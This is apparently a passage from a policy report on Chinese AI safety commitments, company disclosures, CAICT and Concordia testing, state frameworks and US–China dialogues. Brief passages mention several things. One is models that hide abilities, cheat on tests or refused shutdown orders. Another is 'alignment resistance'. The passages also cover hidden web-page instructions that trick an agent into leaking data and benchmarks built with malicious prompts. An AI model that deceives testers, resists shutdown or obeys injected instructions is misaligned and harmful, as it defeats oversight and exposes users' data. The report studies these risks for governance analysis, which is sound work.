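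The sixth promise changed more. CAICT described the new wording as an addition on preventing frontier risks. It commits signatories to assess how people might abuse AI "in high-risk scenarios", which fits the warning about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that CAICT's head gave at the same plenary session. But the revision dropped the earlier wording about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which in 2024 had been the closest the companies came to acknowledging loss of control. The drafters may only have been making room, and the preamble still mentions unpredictable risks, but the revised text is stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. The scientists at IDAIS made a similar shift in London nine months later.

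Who signed the document is disputed. AI Frontiers reported that several key companies, especially DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. That would mean DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, had backed out within eight months. The opposing view is that there was no second round, because the document was only the alliance's plan for further work and no company had yet been asked to sign it.

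CAICT's own accounts mostly contradict AI Frontiers. According to the preamble, the members of CnAISDA launched the framework, and the founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, not private developers. The head of CAICT released the text with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state think tank, and CAICT's announcement includes no list of companies. Six months later, in its January 2026 report, CAICT counted the companies that had signed the December 2024 pledge, but said of the 2025 framework only that it had led the release.

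The framework is written as a set of promises and presented as a code of conduct for those who wrote it, so "work plan" doesn't quite describe it. The plan was in the accompanying announcement, where CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice through disclosures and testing. The framework was a revised pledge for industry, but most of the institutions that launched it weren't companies, so DeepSeek's absence isn't evidence that it had retreated. For the same reason, the new promises on misuse and international cooperation did not bind DeepSeek or any other developer when they appeared.

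### What the companies disclosed

CAICT followed up the 2024 pledge by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. In July 2025 eighteen companies, reportedly including DeepSeek, disclosed 43 practices on a public website. The disclosures covered all six promises in the pledge and gave details of the companies' safety teams, risk baselines, methods of attacking their own models, and emergency procedures.

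Eighteen companies described 43 practices within seven months, which is better than nothing. In the terms used for costly signals, this was a small installment cost, since the companies had to do some work and accept a little scrutiny. But they averaged fewer than two and a half practices each, against six promises, and they chose which practices to describe.

CAICT's January 2026 report advises developers to set one kind of limit for legal and content risks and another for frontier risks. Its example of the first is Alibaba, which manages personal data, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. Its example of the second is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its examples of tests for models that hide their abilities or behave differently under observation are also Western, including work by Anthropic and Apollo Research. CAICT had just collected disclosures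 from eighteen Chinese companies, so it would have had every reason to include a good example of a frontier threshold if any of them had offered one.

The same report describes other weaknesses. Large companies often put AI safety in one department, which then struggles to get the rest of the group to act. Companies keep information about risks and incidents to themselves, and the industry has no agreed safety benchmark, so results from different testers are hard to compare. CAICT had collected the companies' accounts but had not yet built a way to verify them. The report suggests that pledges, supervised trials and outside partners could be used in future to ensure that companies' disclosures are true.

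Companies take more concrete steps when a regulator is watching. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) against abuses of AI, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. A digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) lists the large companies' responses. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, Zhipu built a model to moderate text and images, and Huawei's app store began checking whether AI services had registered with the state and labelled their output. MiniMax worked on detecting and blocking people who used its models to write viruses and phishing software.

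MiniMax's measure would also reduce a danger that worries foreign safety researchers. The other measures mostly concern registration and forbidden content. The campaign is good evidence that the state can change company practice in a few months when it wants to, but the state has not yet used that power on dangerous capabilities. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan has explained that Chinese rules don't require developers of frontier models to test them regularly in this way. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reporting to the government.

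### Frontier safety policies and the case of Z.ai

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Zhipu had nine months to do so, but MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the summit opened and had little chance of meeting the deadline. AI Frontiers found that none of the three had kept its Seoul promises. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework of red and yellow lines, but it doesn't apply to private companies.

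Z.ai comes closest to being an exception. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight leading developers for signatures and found none from the leadership of the other seven. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud did.

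Only one of the eight companies had a leader who publicly backed a ban, and that company was Chinese. Its leader, Zhang, had signed the Beijing red lines nineteen months earlier, so his support for limits on AI was not new. The statement he backed goes well beyond anything in the AIIA pledge. However, he risked little by supporting a ban, because it would apply to every company and affect the leading developers first.

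Z.ai had not turned its leader's words into a plan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, listed Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose leaders speak openly about existential risk. The reviewers criticized all four for not yet producing quantitative safety plans or credible ways of monitoring and controlling models inside the company, though the three Western firms had at least published frameworks.

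Since then, Z.ai employees have worked on the open-weight risk framework, and the company has chosen a staged release for its GLM-5.3 model, as Concordia AI reported in early September 2026. A staged release gives up some of the attention and adoption that come with a full launch, so it is a greater sacrifice for a company than signing a letter. It is little evidence, however, of whether Z.ai would slow its training.

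### How outsiders test Chinese models

CAICT runs the most regular tests in China. It launched its safety benchmark with more than thirty organisations. The benchmark uses over a million test items and more than twenty methods of attack, such as instructions hidden in a prompt. The first version covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics. A 2025 revision has five parts: content, protection, application, scenarios and frontier risks.

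Jeffrey Ding has since withdrawn his judgement that the benchmark had narrowed to testing little besides hallucination, because he had missed a detailed set of tests for models that write code. CAICT built these tests by turning fragments of real open-source software into risky requests and adding malicious instructions. The set has over 15,000 items in nine programming languages and uses thirteen methods of attack.

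In July 2025 CAICT, which had drafted the safety pledge, ran the coding tests on fifteen models from three companies that had signed it: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it.

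These results are more believable because they are more damaging than one would expect from a state think tank that also promotes the industry. But CAICT mostly withheld the names, so customers can't use the anonymous ratings to avoid bad models, and the companies responsible lose no reputation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and company commitments, and that role depends on companies' cooperation. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. Because entry is voluntary, companies probably submit the models they expect to pass.

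The coding tests measure whether a model will do harm when asked, not whether it could run an attack alone, help a novice with a weapon or deceive its testers.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from fifteen Chinese and Western developers. It gives each model a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as capability, because the GPT and Claude families are among the most capable but consistently score low.

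*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the platform's results from the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model had risen by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control. These running maximums can never fall, and a single careless release can raise them, so the trends for each model family are more useful. The cyberattack indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families all rose early in the year and later fell. This suggests that Chinese developers were adding safeguards, or at least that their newer models refused more often.

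Later reports are less encouraging. Concordia AI concluded in its summary of the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The companies' pledges and the regulator's campaign have the same imbalance. They give companies reasons to block harmful requests but hardly any to study whether a model would resist its operators.

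Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at that year's conference in Shanghai. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from changes to the platform, since the two versions may not be comparable, but models had also become far more capable in the intervening months. Concordia AI works with people whose models it assesses, including staff at Z.ai, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Its threshold does not bind any developer, and a Chinese company whose model crossed it would not have broken the AIIA pledge.

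### DeepSeek from V3.2 to V4

DeepSeek had signed the promise to test models before release and disclose their risks, but outsiders can learn little from its signature. CAICT and the fintech company Ant Group tested its R1 model and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories", which they labelled a new kind of content risk. Researchers at Peking University found that a single short phrase about paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly. Both are real faults, but they have little to do with catastrophic risks.

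In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which it presented as slightly behind the best American models. Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the accompanying report did not mention any pre-release safety evaluation. He acknowledged that the company might have run tests without publishing them. He also thought V3.2 was unlikely to be dangerous, because it probably wasn't capable enough.

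Hashim objected to the habit of releasing models without testing them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices with biological weapons, and a DeepSeek model would presumably reach the same point before long. A company that doesn't test its models would have no way of knowing when that happened, and it could not take back weights that thousands of people had downloaded. Hashim compared this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates.

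Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek kept the AIIA pledge's second promise, which covers testing. It seems to have broken the fifth, which requires signatories to disclose their safety measures and the risks of their models, because it published a model report with no safety results. The company might reply that its disclosure the previous July was enough. There is no sign that the alliance or CAICT objected, so any breach seems to have had no consequences.

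Hashim argues that DeepSeek's silence also harms everyone else. It strengthens the case for tighter chip controls and the American argument that holding back a dangerous model is pointless if someone in China will release one anyway. If he is right, a Chinese company could make a Western slowdown less likely by not publishing tests it may have run.

DeepSeek had moved on to its V4 series by the summer of 2026, and Bloomberg reported the release of an experimental V4 Flash model on 21 August. Outside opinion of its safety work had not improved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, gave DeepSeek a failing grade, the only one for a Chinese company. DeepSeek did make one change during the CAC's campaign, adding anomaly-detection algorithms to its data collection and preparation. Data poisoning was one of the abuses the regulator had singled out,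 and DeepSeek had promised to guard against it in December 2024.

### Western signatories

Chinese companies were probably not the only ones to fall short of the commitments made at Seoul, which twenty companies signed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Even if all three Chinese signatories lacked a framework, several others may have lacked one too, though twelve is a minimum.

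The leading American companies had all published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic's and xAI's as substantially implemented and OpenAI's as in progress. It was unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

Those ratings relied partly on the companies' answers to a survey, and xAI's rating looks generous. The institute's own index a month later found that xAI's framework covered a narrow range of risks and didn't explain what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. Meta's framework was relatively comprehensive, but it set the trigger for action too high and didn't make clear who would decide. By July 2026 xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The French company Mistral came last and also failed. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments.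 Anthropic had the highest overall grade, and OpenAI was strongest on risk assessment.

The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group that organised the 2023 call for a pause, and its index rewards openness. Its reviewers can't distinguish a company that tests in private from one that doesn't test. This may be unfair to Chinese firms that report to regulators and publish little in English, although public disclosure was among their commitments. The grades don't divide clearly by country, since one American, one Chinese and one European company failed.

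Anthropic, the top-ranked company, also weakened its commitments in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The dropped pledge had been the best-known version of the promise that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI made when they signed the Seoul commitments. None of the three has a significant lead over its competitors, so Anthropic's new condition would not require them to pause.

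## How expert warnings entered Chinese state policy

Chinese companies lose almost nothing when they break a safety pledge, so any real limit on frontier AI in China would probably have to come from the state. Chinese leaders have taken up some of what the scientists told them. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the leaders moved from warning about reckless competition to warning that people could lose control of AI. The scientists also got a national association, and one of them now chairs the group that drafts safety standards. The binding rules officials wrote in the same period cover AI companions, ethics reviews and similar matters, but none limits how capable a model may become.

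### How the advisers built CnAISDA

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which a Chinese delegation attended. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to that summit, which gave a small group of Chinese advisers, chiefly Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, a foreign precedent to use at home.

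At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. A month later the Party leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, and adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The plenum grouped this goal with public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation of the goal mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but a provincial official soon wrote in People's Daily calling for research on "frontier safety technology".

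Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared claiming the title. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed the United Nations a slide with yet another name. The government avoided choosing a winner by backing a coalition, CnAISDA, which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, but that is when Singer and colleagues published their study.

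The members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development. It is a body under the industry ministry that supports trade associations and does some work for the military industry. It may be there to handle administration, or to argue for development among people who mostly care about safety.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support" without naming a ministry. Singer and colleagues think the backer may have been the NDRC, the economic planning commission. In June 2025 they could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget for CnAISDA, while the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA listed a phone number and address at Tsinghua, its website was only in English, and it showed few signs of taking on work inside China, such as testing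 models. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris was bolder than the institution itself. In it, the members call for the world to have the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, and for scientists and governments to agree on red lines. In the English version, they also ask scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version mentions early warning about such systems but not thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold specifies when a government should act, which a warning alone does not do.

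CnAISDA's public record since then is thin. Its members launched the revised industry pledge in July 2025, and it took part in workshops and policy discussions at WAIC a year later. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the Asia Society, argues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues) that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He sees a division of labour, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical means of testing models while institutions in Beijing work out which risks to test for. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

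### From the "stop button" to Xi's speech

The strongest early wording came from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council on 18 July 2023 that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng warned of human extinction at the same briefing. Zhang didn't say who should be able to stop AI systems or which systems he meant, and he was speaking about global rules.

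In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. He said China was ready to discuss robust rules under the United Nations. Concordia AI treated this as a warning against unchecked global competition, but the complaint also suited a country under American chip controls. Ding named no steps that China would take on its own.

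The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. Afterwards it warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think this suggests that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. That is possible, but Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo, is not among the founders they describe and had no known record of public remarks on frontier safety. Governments also set up monitoring, warnings and emergency plans for floods and epidemics, so officials could have proposed the same measures without help from AI scientists.

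At WAIC that July, Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as a driving force of industrial change and an international public good. It includes safety in its call for a widely recognised governance framework.

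Experts writing under official auspices went further than Li. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report that Zeng had led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including suspending risky experiments and halting deployment. But Concordia AI noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

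Li was blunter in Dalian in June 2026, when he spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses". He warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Standard. He was talking about technology in general, with AI as the leading example.

Xi Jinping then gave the opening speech at WAIC for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he wanted to make sure that AI "is always under human control" and promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He repeated the Politburo's call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Instead of Zhang's stop button, he used the image of a horse, saying that China's policies would ensure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

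The first of the four main points in his speech was openness and innovation, and the second was risk. He ended the risk section by objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security, a remark plainly aimed at Washington. All his specific promises were about spreading AI: 5,000 training places for developing countries, cooperation centres with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise any money for safety research or any test that a Chinese model would have to pass.

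Human control is the idea in state policy that can be traced most clearly to the experts. In 2021 a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to always be under human control. Xi used nearly the same words five years later. The phrase could have reached him through other documents, and it suits the Party's general preference for control. DigiChina's contributors point out that "controllability" in Chinese policy may refer to political control or cybersecurity, but Xi's sentence about human control is hard to read as a remark about censorship.

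Xi left out the rest of the scientists' vocabulary, including red lines, thresholds, and catastrophic and existential risk, all of which CnAISDA had put in its Paris document. These terms are also missing from Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, which the Chinese hosts issued after the meeting. The hosts did repeat almost exactly the scientists' passage on keeping AI from terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. That list is stock language in Chinese diplomacy, so the scientists had probably borrowed it from officials.

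One sentence in the chair's statement concerns AI development itself. After describing possible threats to power grids, banks and telecoms, the hosts wrote that the world's leading AI companies "should advance R&D with prudence", give large models the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. In July 2026 most of those companies were American. A Chinese regulator could cite the sentence to DeepSeek, but it doesn't specify what prudence requires, and in the same statement the hosts called innovation the "core driving force" of AI development.

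### Why CAICT ranked loss of control so low

Leaders' speeches seldom show how officials rank one danger against another. A state think tank did this on 24 November 2025, when CAICT released a 58-page report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, the report's framework for setting priorities uses three variables: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how far the technology behind it has matured. The results were as follows:

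| Priority | Type of risk | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Dangers that existing systems already cause (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Fairly low severity, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term, with immature technology |
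| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with a limited scope | Little present threat |

CAICT's framework ranks a chatbot that leaks data above the loss of human control. This is almost unavoidable, because a danger nobody has seen yet scores low on two of the three variables, however severe it would be. Multiplying severity by likelihood could easily reverse the order. The ranking makes sense if humans would lose control gradually, because officials would have time to move the risk up the list, and CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It would be a bad guide if the loss came within months.

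In Shanghai four months earlier, two CAICT officials had signed the IDAIS warning about deceptive models. Their institute's report described "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk, so its staff knew the evidence, but they evidently thought it called for observation more than for rules. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, which the head of CAICT had raised in public.

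It appears to be the report that Jeffrey Ding translated in ChinAI. That report has four authors, who come from CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the public security ministry. If it is the same report, the ranking carries more official weight than a think tank's usual work.

In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions.

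### What became binding

China has binding AI rules, and officials enforce some of them vigorously. The rules' relevance to a slowdown in AI development depends on whether any of them takes effect while a company is training a model.

| Measure | Legal force | What it covers | Limit on training or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Services offered to the public; security assessment and filing, mostly concerned with forbidden content | None |
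| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | AI projects at universities, institutes and companies | Review before a project goes ahead; no known ceiling on capability |
| Rules on human-like services, in force July 2026 | Binding | Services that offer continuous emotional interaction | None |
| Guidance on AI agents, 2026 | Warnings, guides and draft standards | Installing and running agents | None |
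| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Not binding | Nearly every kind of AI risk | Advice only |

The ethics measures come closest to limiting development. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued the final version on 2 April 2026. Every organisation they cover must have an ethics committee review its AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but officials removed that qualification. A committee could in principle refuse a large training run, but the company either sets up the committee itself or pays a service centre to do the review, and a refusal would block the company's own main product. The standards reviewers will use to assess risk have not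 been issued yet.

Officials relaxed parts of the rules on human-like AI services before issuing them. The December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in cases such as a user talking of suicide. The final version, issued by the CAC and four other agencies in April 2026, instead requires providers to take "necessary" measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Officials also narrowed the scope to services with continuous emotional interaction and exempted tutoring and office tools. However, they tightened protection for children and banned virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI had expected officials to drop requirements that companies would find hard to meet.

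Chinese authorities responded faster to AI agents. OpenClaw, an agent that people install and run themselves, spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security flaws in it. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a manual on using it safely, which the ministry called "safe lobster farming". The standards committee TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the program. TC260 then published a 90-page report listing eleven threats from agents and countermeasures to them, including ways for people to intervene and limits on how independently an agent may act. It also proposed eight new standards, on subjects such as security testing and cooperation between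 agents.

These documents are mostly about stolen data and malicious plug-ins, but limits on an agent's autonomy would also help prevent loss of control. China's security agencies produced them within about three months of a popular product causing trouble. Scientists had been warning about more distant dangers since the late 2010s, but their warnings had led to much less government action.

### The frameworks and the standards

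Of the Chinese state documents described here, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework reflects expert concerns most fully. The first version, released in September 2024, already included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The second, released a year later, introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the criteria as where a system is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. The last criterion is the nearest thing to a capability threshold in any of these documents, though nothing happens automatically when a model reaches a higher grade. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the framework as non-binding but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

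The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it under the CAC's guidance with the CAC's technical centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Gu, a commentator on the Korean news site OhmyNews, describes its treatment of agents as a kind of personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when retiring it. The framework also discusses models that cheated on tests or refused an order to shut down. It lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a risk inherent in AI, which no IDAIS statement had done. The next day, China's foreign ministry cited the framework when reporters asked about American warnings.

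Experts are also more directly involved in writing the standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of his deputies is Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement. At the first meeting Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but the six priorities TC260 published for the year were the classification of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, human-like services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Only the work on agents and guardrails comes close to addressing the risks Zhou raised.

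China's first national standards on AI security, which TC260 finished in 2025, had also covered only current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Concordia AI has since joined Zhou's working group, so it now reports on a process it takes part in.

### The law that hasn't come

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The legislature's later plans have been vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded in late 2025 that a law was not an urgent priority. Three groups of scholars, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University, have published their own drafts.

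In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, Zhou Hui, the Academy's leading author, cited scientists' warnings about superintelligence and proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. This is the most important idea for a slowdown and the nearest Chinese equivalent to Zhang Jun's stop button. It covers development, which China's present rules on public services do not. Zhou proposed adding the safety valve after a general law had passed, and he admitted that legal scholars disagreed on whether such a law was needed.

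Officials have given little encouragement to calls for a unified AI law. In April 2026, as scholars published many proposals, state media ran two articles opposing such a law. One argued that "conditions are not ripe", and the other that a unified law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Nanjing's draft, released the same month, is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later rules. A short law might have a better chance of passing, but it would put off the difficult decisions about dangerous models.

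### Pace or management

So far the experts have influenced how China manages AI but not how fast the country develops it. Officials accepted proposals that fit their existing work, such as monitoring, emergency plans, standards and foreign representation. They left out proposals that could stop a company: thresholds, compulsory safety cases and independent approval before further training.

Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thinks China's safety community now deserves to be taken seriously. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. China had no frontier AI rule in 2026, but one could still follow, because Chinese regulators often test an idea in a framework, then turn it into a standard, and only later make it compulsory.

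The evidence from inside the system is less promising. Alvin Graylin, who wrote the first part of the same Asia Society report, heard at WAIC that regulators were still concerned mainly with information and content. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support, and that talks about criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly concluded in 2025 that much of the academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy. The framework has gone through three editions without a compulsory test for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the experts lack real power over pace.

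China has also turned to export controls on AI. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials might tighten controls on advanced models, after meetings with technology companies about restricting foreign access to the strongest ones, including unreleased models. By late October, Concordia AI was analysing new Chinese controls on AI exports, which it did not think meant the end of open-weight models. Export controls limit foreign access to a model but do not stop Chinese laboratories from training it.

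The leadership has the power to stop a laboratory even though no law provides for it. Party channels, investors or a telephone call to a founder would all be quicker than legislation, and Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. If the Politburo became frightened enough to halt a training run, it could probably do so without the safety valve that Zhou Hui wants, and outsiders who watch only the rules would have very little warning.

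## From unofficial talks to US–China government talks

If China's leaders decided to hold back frontier AI, the American government might first learn of it in talks between the two governments. Organisers of unofficial dialogues hope their meetings prepare the ground for such talks. They usually cite Pugwash as a precedent, a series of Cold War conferences that admirers credit with helping to bring about the 1963 test ban and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Historians can trace at least some ideas from Pugwash to national leaders. Nobody has yet traced ideas from the AI dialogues in the same way, although American and Chinese officials now discuss several subjects that scientists raised earlier.

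### What Pugwash contributed

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scholars did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the conferences have continued since. Participants attended as individuals, as they do at IDAIS, but many had close links to their governments. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

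Underground explosions were the main obstacle to a full nuclear test ban because they are hard to tell from small earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to Soviet territory, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. At the unofficial Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to record tremors without foreign staff. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

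The offer failed, partly because of other informal talks. Khrushchev believed that the Americans had already agreed to about three inspections, since American advisers had mentioned low numbers in private conversations. When Kennedy's negotiators asked for more, he felt cheated. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. The scientists had helped both governments understand what each could detect, but three other things mattered more. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, the public was angry about radioactive fallout, and each country could detect most forbidden tests with its own instruments.

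Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the ABM Treaty. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, two American physicists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet participants mostly disagreed. In June 1967 Premier Kosygin was still telling President Johnson that defences were harmless and that offensive weapons were the problem. Scientists kept arguing about missile defences at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group, and some of the Soviet participants advised their own leaders. By the time official arms talks opened in late 1969, the Soviet government was willing to limit defences.

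That took more than five years of repeated meetings, and circumstances helped. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, its defences around Moscow were unimpressive, and the US Senate had voted narrowly to fund an American system that the Soviets wanted to stop. Each side could also use satellites to count the other's launch sites without permission.

*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence. Evangelista has also explained why that influence could be strong in a country as closed as the Soviet Union. Outsiders struggled to reach anyone with power there, but a leader who accepted an idea could act on it without having to win over many others. If China works in the same way, one good conversation between Andrew Yao and a Politburo member could affect policy more than a statement with many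 signatures. Foreigners would see almost nothing of this influence until the policy changed.

China's part in this history is less encouraging. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan went to the first Pugwash conference, but Chinese scientists stopped attending in the early 1960s, as Beijing fell out with Moscow, and did not return until the 1980s. Beijing denounced the 1963 treaty as a fraud, refused to sign it, and exploded its first atomic bomb the following year. It thought the treaty let the strongest powers keep their arsenals while making it harder for others to catch up. A Chinese official could easily see Amodei's plan, which combines slower frontier AI work with tighter chip controls, the same way.

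### Unofficial channels on AI besides IDAIS

The longest-running US–China dialogue on AI appears to be the one between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Fu Ying's security centre at Tsinghua. It began in 2019 and has dealt mainly with AI in national security, including military uses. Its participants include former officials and retired officers, who are closer to their governments than most computer scientists are but have much less contact with AI developers.

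Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and the big Chinese developers did not take part. American participants could describe how their companies tested models, but no Chinese participant could promise that a Chinese company would do the same.

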